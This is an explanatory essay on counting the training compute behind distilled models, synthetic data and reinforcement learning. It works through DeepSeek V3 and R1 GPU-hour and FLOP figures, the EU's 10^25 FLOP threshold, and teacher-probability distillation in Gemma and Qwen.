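# Counting the compute behind distilled models, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

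## What training compute is and which parts the weights do not show

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Training the largest language models takes more than 10^25 FLOP. People outside engineering care about the count because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because compute costs money and uses electricity. The European Union and some American states have written FLOP counts into law.

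Training compute was easy to define when a developer trained one model on text that people had written. Many models are now made in other ways. In distillation, a large model (the teacher) writes text or supplies probabilities, and a smaller model (the student) learns from them. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating this material often takes far more operations than the student's own training, but none of those operations updates the student's weights. The total for the same student can differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on which operations are counted.

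### Where the operations go

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and an "8-billion-parameter" model has eight billion of them. In a forward pass, the computer predicts the next token by combining the incoming text with the weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer compares the prediction with the actual next token, then works back through the layers to find whether to raise or lower each weight.

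The costs follow from this almost directly. In a forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because (as *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weights coding model, explains) the computer needs gradients for each layer's weights and also for the layer's inputs. That makes 2N + 4N = 6N for every token of training text:

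training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues. It ignores attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues judged this safe as long as the model's internal width is more than about a twelfth of the text length, as it is for large models on ordinary documents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that includes text lengths, and that difference is small enough to ignore here.

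In "mixture of experts" models, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. For these models, N has to be the number of parameters active per token, which can be a small part of the total.

The other standard estimate starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with the two to four months that large training runs usually take. Across 23 models that allowed both estimates,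 the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

The two formulas do not measure quite the same thing. The token formula covers the passes that train the model, and requires N and D (the number of tokens) for each phase. The chip formula covers whatever the chips did. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list an unnamed language model of about one billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the token formula, that total implies more than 100 trillion training tokens, about three times the 36 trillion used for another small model on the same list. Either utilisation was far below 50%, or the chips also did something other than train this model, such as running a teacher, and the total does not show which.

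Generating text takes less compute per token than training on it. The model runs one forward pass for each token and no backward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations. The same is true when a teacher reads existing text and supplies its probabilities for each next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer expression than 2N because the small models and long texts in its experiments make attention a noticeable share of the compute. For a teacher with hundreds of billions of parameters, 2N is close enough.

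Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it if the same model does both, but in distillation a much larger model usually generates the tokens.

### What an observer can read from the weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them with the files needed to run the model, and count the parameters. The download also shows the architecture. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, reports that the 405B model has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 128 attention heads, and the downloaded arrays and settings would show the same figures. The numerical format (how many bits each weight takes up) is visible too, but it may differ from the format used in training because developers can compress weights afterwards.

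Released weights give the parameter count N directly, but outsiders have to estimate it for a closed model. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) does this by feeding closed models fragments of famous texts and measuring how often they predict the next word correctly. The result is a conservative lower bound on size.

The weights do not show D, the number of training tokens. Training changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, so the file is the same size after 36 trillion tokens as after 1 trillion. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, lists the company's own 8-billion-parameter model at 1 trillion tokens and 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 36 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The two downloads are about the same size, but their training compute differs by a factor of 35, not counting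 any compute used by teacher models.

In a narrow setting, the values of the weights hold a trace of how much data was used in training. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on small sets of pictures with LoRA, which trains a compact add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Smaller sets left larger numbers in the add-on, probably because the model overfits a handful of pictures faster. A simple classifier could then estimate the number of pictures behind a new add-on, with an average error of 0.36 when the true number was between one and six. With sets of 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 pictures, it identified the right size 92% of the time.

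But the classifier needs dozens of example add-ons to the same base model, made from datasets of known size. Applying the method to a language model's main training would require training many comparable language models on known amounts of text. For large models, that would take more compute than the training run being measured.

Other work recovers the kind of data a developer used rather than the amount. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes how to pick texts from a large public corpus that can stand in for a model's unknown fine-tuning data, and shows that training on them gives a model close to the original. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, work from the list of tokens that comes with a model. The order of that list reflects how common each token was in the text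 the developer used to build it. Their estimates of the proportions of different kinds of data came within about 3% in the best cases. However, knowing that a fifth of a corpus was computer code does not help estimate the compute unless the size of the corpus is also known.

Test scores rise fairly predictably with compute, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that do unusually well for their declared totals. Distillation is one way to get such a model. In a case they cite, a 1.3-billion-parameter model went from 45% to 68% on a standard set of school mathematics problems after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data (training text that a model has written). The fine-tuning took only about 2% as much compute as the original training. An unusually high score may therefore be a sign that the declared total leaves out some compute. It does not show what was left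 out, and clever engineering or good human-written data could also explain the score.

An observer depends on documents for the rest: how many tokens the model was trained on, whether it had a teacher and which one, how much of the training text was machine-generated, and how many answers the model generated during reinforcement learning. If the developer publishes none of this, even the simplest total for training compute is a guess.

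### Update, generation and teacher-training compute

It helps to split the total into three layers.

*Update compute* is the compute used in the forward and backward passes that change the final model's weights. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens estimates it.

*Generation compute* is the compute used to produce training material, which can be synthetic text, a teacher's probabilities, or rollouts (the complete answers a model generates for scoring in reinforcement learning). The estimate is 2 × the generating model's parameter count × the number of tokens it processes. Strictly, those tokens include prompts as well as output.

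*Teacher-training compute* is the compute somebody used earlier to train the model that produced the training material. If a model generates its own rollouts, there is no separate teacher, so there is no teacher-training compute to count.

The division is not peculiar to people who want to regulate compute. Busbridge and colleagues, who work mostly at Apple and wanted to know when distillation pays, write the cost of a distilled model as a sum of the same three terms, for the case in which the teacher supplies probabilities:

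total ≈ 3F(student) × student tokens + F(teacher) × student tokens + 3F(teacher) × teacher tokens

Here F is the compute for one forward pass per token, and the factor of 3 covers a forward pass plus a backward pass that takes twice as much compute. The original equation has a switch in front of each of the two teacher terms. A developer can set the middle term to zero if the teacher's probabilities come from storage, and the last term to zero if the teacher already existed. All four combinations occur in practice, which is a large part of why developers can quote such different totals in good faith.

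Generating training data can take more compute than updating the weights, even without a teacher model. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before every move. Erben and colleagues put the compute for choosing one move in self-play at about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, some 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to train the network on that move.

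Generation compute also includes the samples that the developer discards. A developer may have a teacher model write ten or a hundred answers to each question and train the student only on the best one. A discarded answer takes as much compute to generate as a retained one of the same length, so generation compute rises tenfold or a hundredfold while update compute stays the same. The finished dataset contains only the retained answers, so even someone who has all of it cannot work out how much compute it took to make.

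### An 8-billion-parameter student and a 405-billion-parameter teacher

Suppose a student model with 8 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, all generated by a teacher model, Llama 3.1 405B. The student is hypothetical, but its size and token count are ordinary and match those of DatologyAI's model. The teacher has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

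| What one counts | Arithmetic | FLOP | Relative to updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update compute | 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 1 |
| Generation compute, every token kept | 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion | 8.1 × 10^23 | about 17 |
| Generation compute, one token in ten kept | 2 × 405 billion × 10 trillion | 8.1 × 10^24 | about 170 |
| Teacher-training compute | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 790 |

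If every token is kept, the three layers total about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student's own updates make up roughly 1/800 of that.

The ratio is the teacher's size divided by three times the student's, or 405 / (3 × 8) ≈ 17, because the number of tokens cancels. So generation takes more compute than updates whenever the teacher is more than three times as large as the student, even if the developer keeps every token. If the student reads the same text four times, updates take four times as much compute and the ratio drops to about 4. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, the ratio rises to about 170. If the developer keeps fewer than about one token in 47, generation takes more compute than training the teacher did, and none of it shows in the student's weights.

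This simplified example leaves out the prompts, the attention term and any compute Meta used on the teacher after its main training run. It also counts only one generation of teacher, although a teacher can have a teacher of its own. Including these would not change the order of the rows.

*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists three compute figures in one table for Google's Gemma 3 12B, a model that learned from a teacher's probabilities. The figure is 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP for the model alone, 2.46 × 10^24 with the teacher's forward passes added, and 5.80 × 10^24 with the teacher's training added as well. The last increase almost exactly matches the compute that the table gives for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so that model is evidently the assumed teacher. The largest figure is about four times the smallest, compared with about 800 times in the worked example, mostly because the assumed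 teacher here is only a little over twice the size of its student.

### What the total is for

Which layers belong in the total may depend on why someone wants it.

A law that uses compute as a proxy for capability needs a compute count that rises with capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Counting only updates puts the student model in the worked example at about a two-hundredth of that threshold, while counting all three layers puts it at nearly four times the threshold. The choice of layers therefore determines whether the presumption applies to such a model.

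The natural aim of an energy footprint is to include everything that drew power because of the model. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, metered a single H100 while a 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote answers and smaller students trained on them. Training a 1-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers took 5.35 kWh, which was 0.95 kWh less than training an identical student on the dataset's original answers. But the teacher had used 10.60 kWh to write its answers. With preparation and testing included, the total was 16.65 kWh with the teacher and 7.00 kWh without it, for students of nearly the same quality. Neither total includes the energy used to train the teacher. The two methods would use the same energy per student if about eleven such students shared one set of answers, which raises the question of how to divide the teacher's energy among them.

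Those measurements also show the risk of inferring energy use from FLOP. By the rule above, a teacher 32 times the student's size should use nearly 11 times as much compute as the student's updates, but the measured energy ratio was only 2. The students trained until they stopped improving, so they probably went over the text several times, and a very small model may also leave much of a large chip idle.

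Surveys of energy use across many models cannot meter the chips directly, so they use the formula. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training open models, multiplies parameters by tokens by 6 and notes that the right factor might be anywhere from 5 to 8. For the student model in the worked example, that range gives 4.0 × 10^22 to 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This uncertainty is much smaller than the generation compute, which the formula omits.

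The compute needed to *reproduce* a distilled model depends on what one already has. Someone with the teacher's text needs to count only the student's training updates. Someone with only the teacher's weights also needs to count generating the text, including any that is discarded. Someone with neither has to count the teacher's training as well, and distillation is then probably the wrong plan. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a teacher has to be trained for a single student, using the same compute to train the student directly on the data produces a better student. Distillation did better only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size.

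A partial count misleads most in efficiency claims, because "we built this for very little" sounds like it covers everything the model required. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of 6 million dollars. Part of V3's training used outputs from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the 6 million dollars does not include the cost of training R1.

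## DeepSeek-V3, R1 and the small models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek has published GPU-hours, token counts and step counts for most of the training behind V3 and R1, so outsiders can check the 6-million-dollar figure with arithmetic. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, used an early R1-type model to help train V3, and used V3 to help train the final R1. It then trained six smaller models on the same material as R1.

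### The order of training

DeepSeek first trained V3-Base, a base model, which means it had learned to predict text but had not yet had the further training, called post-training, that makes a model useful for answering questions. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3-Base is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The text came from web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data. But DeepSeek disclosed in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*, that some of the crawled pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. Generating those answers also took compute, and nobody can now work out how much.

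DeepSeek then trained V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, on questions with checkable answers, and called the result R1-Zero. According to the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, a program scored them, and the update favoured answers that scored above the average for their question. In 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

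To get a more readable model, DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions, kept the correct and legible answers, and had V3 tidy them up. It fine-tuned V3-Base on these answers and ran another round of reinforcement learning. The resulting intermediate model wrote several answers to each question in a large set, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 samples on other subjects such as writing and translation, partly by reusing V3's post-training data. To produce R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, fine-tuned it on all 800,000 samples, and ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning.

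Restarting from V3-Base affects the compute count because R1 learned from text that R1-Zero and the intermediate model wrote, instead of inheriting their weights. Those models are its teachers, so R1 is itself a distilled model. It also got most of its mathematical ability this way. It scored 78.1% on AIME after fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, before the last round of reinforcement learning, and 79.8% after that round.

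In V3's own post-training, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on 1.5 million examples. For the reasoning questions, it first generated answers with what the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". Those answers were accurate but long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models for particular subjects on a mixture of original and R1-style answers, then used the specialists to write the final reasoning data. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, the older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers and people checked them.

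V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. The internal teacher must have been an earlier related model rather than the finished R1, because the finished R1 was trained partly on text that the finished V3 had generated or edited.

DeepSeek made the six small models last. It started with four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. It fine-tuned each one on the 800,000 samples for two or three passes and used no reinforcement learning.

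### GPU-hours, dollars and exclusions

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800 chips, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips. The dollar figures are based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H800, not on what DeepSeek paid. The last column converts the hours into FLOP, assuming every stage ran as fast as V3's pretraining.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | FLOP at V3's pretraining speed |
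|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 6 × 10^21 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 6 × 10^21 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 5 × 10^22 |
| R1 total, starting from V3-Base | 147,000 | $294,000 | 1.8 × 10^23 |

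DeepSeek states directly below V3's dollar total that it covers only the official training run. It leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation is a training run that changes or removes one feature to see whether the feature helps.)

The R1 figures start from V3-Base, so they leave out its pretraining. They also leave out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips, because the table counts only H800 hours. The table has no separate line for the reward models that scored answers to open-ended questions, or for fine-tuning the six small models.

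### Converting the hours to FLOP

The token formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pretraining. Dividing by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, the speed used for the last column of the table.

Ege Erdil's reconstruction for Epoch AI, *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, written soon after R1's release, arrives at the same total. Erdil puts utilisation at about 23%, taking the H800's peak as 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and attributes the low figure to the time that chips spend passing tokens between subnetworks on other chips. Erdil thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, although many people suspected at the time that DeepSeek had understated its costs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas and predicts similar figures of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP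 and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its predicted dollar cost is half of DeepSeek's figure because it assumes cheaper compute.

The reinforcement learning is much harder to convert. At V3's pretraining speed, R1-Zero's 101,000 hours would be 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. But one can also count the tokens. With 512 answers per step, 10,400 steps produce 5.3 million answers. Erdil read an average length of about 4,000 tokens off a chart in the original R1 paper, which would make 21 billion tokens. Generation and training together take 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so the total is:

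8 × 37 billion × 21 billion ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a twentieth of the figure calculated from chip-hours. The two figures match only if the chips ran at a little over 1% of their peak speed.

The average of 4,000 tokens is probably too low, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200 and the answers became much longer. But even tripling the average and adding the extra attention compute for longer answers only raises utilisation to about 5%. The number of steps is also slightly odd. DeepSeek equates 10,400 steps with 1.6 passes through the questions, which implies about 208,000 questions, but the reasoning data described in the paper adds up to only about 88,000. Fewer steps would mean fewer tokens and even lower utilisation.

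Utilisation this low is plausible because a model generates an answer one token at a time, many chips may sit idle until the longest answer in a batch is finished, and DeepSeek's system moves models in and out of the chips' memory between phases.

Erdil made his estimate before DeepSeek had published the number of answers per step, so he used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and flagged this as his biggest uncertainty. Those settings give 65,536 answers per step, but the real number was 512. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the first phase of reinforcement learning is therefore about a hundred times what the disclosed settings give at the same average answer length.

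His dollar estimate was much closer. He guessed about $1 million for everything between V3 and R1, and DeepSeek later reported $294,000. The estimate was only about three times too high because a second error mostly cancelled the first. He assumed that the chips would be nearly as busy as in pretraining, and dismissed the very low utilisation that would have made the reinforcement learning much more expensive. So the GPU-hours for R1's reinforcement learning are known quite precisely, but the number of operations is uncertain by a factor of up to twenty.

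### The accounts of one distilled model

The 32-billion-parameter student, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is the best example to work through because DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the same base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 804,745 fine-tuning samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens.

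| Entry | Basis | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning it on the samples, two or three passes | 6 × 32 billion × 8.6 to 12.9 billion | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Generating the samples that DeepSeek kept | 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion | 3 × 10^20 |
| Generating all samples, kept and discarded | 5,000 GPU-hours | 3 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^21 |
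| Training R1-Zero and R1 from V3-Base | 142,000 GPU-hours | 9 × 10^21 to 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Training V3-Base | 2,783,000 GPU-hours | 3.4 × 10^24 |

The upper ends of the last two ranges assume V3's pretraining speed. The lower end for R1-Zero and R1 scales up R1-Zero's token count in proportion to the hours. The lower end for all the samples is the compute for the ones DeepSeek kept.

The total is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning that turned a Qwen model into a reasoning model used between 1/4,000 and 1/3,000 of that. At V3's pretraining speed, it would take 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours and cost less than $5,000. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter student would take under 100 GPU-hours at the same speed. That model scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

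Generating the samples that DeepSeek kept took less compute than fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on them. The teacher has 37 billion active parameters, only slightly more than the student, and the student was trained on each sample at least twice. In the example of the 405-billion-parameter teacher, generation took 17 times as much compute as the updates. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, which was trained on the same samples as the 32-billion-parameter one, generation took about three or four times as much compute as fine-tuning.

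It is also debatable whether the students' totals should include the compute used to generate the samples. DeepSeek needed the 800,000 samples for R1 anyway, so training six more models on them took no extra generation compute. Each student's total could include all of that compute, a seventh of it (an equal split among R1 and the six students), or none.

About half of the total is Qwen's pretraining. This changed the student's weights, so it counts as update compute, but Alibaba paid for it. Almost all of the other half went into training V3-Base. The reinforcement learning that gave R1 its reputation is at most 3% of the total.

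### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions, using 512 answers per step as in R1-Zero's training. The table compares the result, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with the distilled model and with R1-Zero. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

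| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (direct reinforcement learning) | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (fine-tuned on the samples) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning on V3-Base) | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |

Direct reinforcement learning brought the model about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on AIME. But distillation scored 25 points higher than the direct run on AIME and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench, probably with less compute on the student itself. If the answers in the direct run also averaged 4,000 tokens, it used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, two or three times as much as the fine-tuning.

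DeepSeek had run a similar test on a smaller scale. It trained Qwen2-Math-7B by reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps. It chose that model because it predates OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could not have included a reasoning model's answers from the web. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%, but it started from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so some of the gap may come from the difference in base models.

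The distilled model's ability seems to come mostly from the compute DeepSeek used to train its teachers. Fine-tuning took little compute because it copied a way of solving problems that V3-Base had already found through millions of attempts. DeepSeek similarly concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

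The comparison does not hold total compute equal, and it leaves out the teacher's compute. The distilled model's training data also covered more subjects, and humans had edited some of the data used at earlier stages. With more compute or a better training recipe, direct reinforcement learning might close some of the gap.

FLOP is also an imperfect measure of capability. By the token formula, Qwen2.5-32B took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain and V3-Base took 3.3 × 10^24. The reinforcement learning runs on the two models were of similar length, with the same number of answers per step and nearly the same number of active parameters. By these estimates the compute was about equal, yet R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME and the Qwen model scored 47.0%. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters in which to store what it learned, although it uses only 37 billion at a time, and its training data was different.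 R1-Zero could also write longer answers towards the end of its training. So although R1-Zero's capability depended on the pretraining of V3-Base, the FLOP used there don't fully explain it.

### Does the 6-million-dollar figure mislead?

Casper and colleagues call DeepSeek's accounting "myopic" because it leaves out the cost of R1, and they conclude that the true cost of making V3 was much greater than 6 million dollars. DeepSeek had not published R1's costs when they wrote.

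The order of training removes most of this charge, because R1 starts from V3-Base, whose cost is already included in V3's $5.576 million. Adding the full cost of a reasoning model, pretraining included, would count the same run twice. Only the cost of training the internal R1 model from V3-Base is missing, and DeepSeek has not published it. If it equaled the cost of the whole R1 project, including R1-Zero, the total would rise by $294,000 to $5.87 million.

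V3's total has other omissions, some of which support Casper and colleagues better than R1 does. It excludes the compute used to train DeepSeek-V2.5, which generated part of V3's post-training data. It may also leave out the specialist models. R1-Zero's training took about 10 GPU-hours per step, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions "hundreds of RL steps" in training a specialist. At R1-Zero's rate, a single specialist could use most of the 5,000 GPU-hours reported for V3's entire post-training. V3-era answers were probably shorter and so took less compute to generate, but it is hard to see how 5,000 GPU-hours could cover several specialists, the data they generated, and V3's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says the total excludes research and ablations, but does not mention teachers or specialists.

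The research that DeepSeek openly excluded looks larger than any of this, and the report has enough detail to price a small part of it. To test two design choices, DeepSeek trained eight experimental models:

- four with 2.4 billion active parameters, on 1.33 trillion tokens each
- four with 20.9 billion active parameters, on 540 or 578 billion tokens each

These eight runs took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the token formula, or 11% of V3's pretraining. At the same speed they would have used 290,000 GPU-hours and cost $580,000, twice as much as R1. Adding them and R1 to the official figure gives about $6.45 million. The eight runs are only the experiments whose sizes are easy to find in the report, and the total excludes failed runs, smaller tests and staff.

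So the figure is sound as the rental cost of V3's final training run, though it may leave out some post-training. It is misleading when quoted as the cost of creating V3 from nothing. Casper and colleagues are right about that, but the unreported cost of R1 is a poor example because it was small. The large omission is the cost of research, which DeepSeek had said it was leaving out.

### Later releases

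*Assembly of Experts* (2025) counts six DeepSeek releases with V3's architecture by the middle of 2025, including an updated V3 in March and a model for formal mathematical proofs in May. All six have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, so you can't tell from a model's size whether it had a few thousand GPU-hours of post-training or a hundred thousand. If they all start from the same pretraining run, its $5.3 million is a shared cost, and assigning all of it to V3 is only a convention.

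The next full design was V4, which DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives parameters and tokens for two versions, enough to estimate the pretraining:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
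| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro's training compute is estimated at three times V3's, and 3% below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Including attention added about 6% to the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. The same correction may not apply to V4-Pro, because V4's attention is designed to need much less compute on long texts, but the margin is small enough that the choice of method could determine whether the estimate reaches the threshold.

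DeepSeek discloses less about the text itself. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the V4 report names no datasets, although DeepSeek describes filtering web data to remove mass-produced, auto-generated content. That would keep out some of the kind of stray machine-written text that got into V3's training data.

Distillation has become the standard procedure in V4's post-training. DeepSeek uses fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. It then trains one final model to match the specialists. The final model writes its own answers, and the specialists provide the target probabilities for each token.

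This adds to the compute per token. If one specialist of V4-Pro's size checks each answer, every token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for the final model to generate, 2 for the specialist to process, and 6 of update compute. The specialists' own reinforcement learning took additional compute and, as with R1-Zero, changed the weights of models other than the one DeepSeek released.

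## Gemma, Qwen3 and training on a teacher's probabilities

DeepSeek's small models were trained on finished answers, which contain only the token the teacher produced at each position. The teacher also computed a probability for every possible token at that position, and a developer who has the teacher's weights can train a student on all of these probabilities. Google pretrained two of its Gemma 2 models this way in 2024. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team used teachers' probabilities in the post-training of six small Qwen3 models. The teacher's forward passes take anywhere from a fraction of the student's own training compute to many times as much, depending on the sizes of the two models.

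### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the student's prediction is from the token that actually comes next:

loss = −log P_student(actual next token)

The loss is zero if the student gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. With a teacher, the target becomes the teacher's whole list of probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the model family, gives this loss as

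loss = −Σ P_teacher(x) × log P_student(x)

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, and both models receive the same preceding text. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In this form the two models need the same vocabulary, because the sum pairs their probabilities token by token. Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens comes from Google's larger Gemini models.

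Suppose a document contains the sentence "She poured herself a cup of tea". Ordinary training raises the student's probability for "tea" and lowers it for everything else, including both "coffee" and "gravel". A teacher might give "coffee" 0.5, "tea" 0.4 and "gravel" almost nothing, and a student trained on those probabilities gets all of them from one position. To learn the same proportions from text alone, it would have to see many similar sentences.

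The idea of training on a teacher's probabilities is older than language models. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an image classifier that gives a picture a probability of 0.9 of being a dog, 0.06 of being a wolf and 0.0001 of being a cat. These probabilities show that the animal looks more like a wolf than a cat, which the label "dog" leaves out. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, argue that probabilities for wrong answers reveal how the teacher generalises, and that the transfer works best when there are many possible answers. A language model has tens or hundreds of thousands of possible next tokens.

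Image researchers often flatten the teacher's probabilities so that the tiny ones affect the loss. Busbridge and colleagues found that student language models did best when the probabilities were left unchanged. Their explanation is that text usually has several valid continuations, so the student should learn the teacher's uncertainty.

Developers can also mix the two losses, giving the teacher's probabilities a weight of λ and the actual text a weight of 1 − λ. This hardly changes the compute, because both losses use the same forward passes.

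### The cost of the teacher's forward passes

Scoring a token takes the teacher as many operations as generating one, so the ratio from the worked example, the teacher's size divided by three times the student's, also applies here.

| Teacher's size relative to the student | Added compute relative to the student's updates |
|---|---|
| Same size | 0.33 |
| 3 times | 1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 |
| 50 times | 17 |

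Scoring text usually takes fewer chip-hours than generating it, though, because the teacher can process all the tokens of a document at once instead of one after another, which keeps the chips busier. Scoring also produces no rejected answers whose compute would have to be counted.

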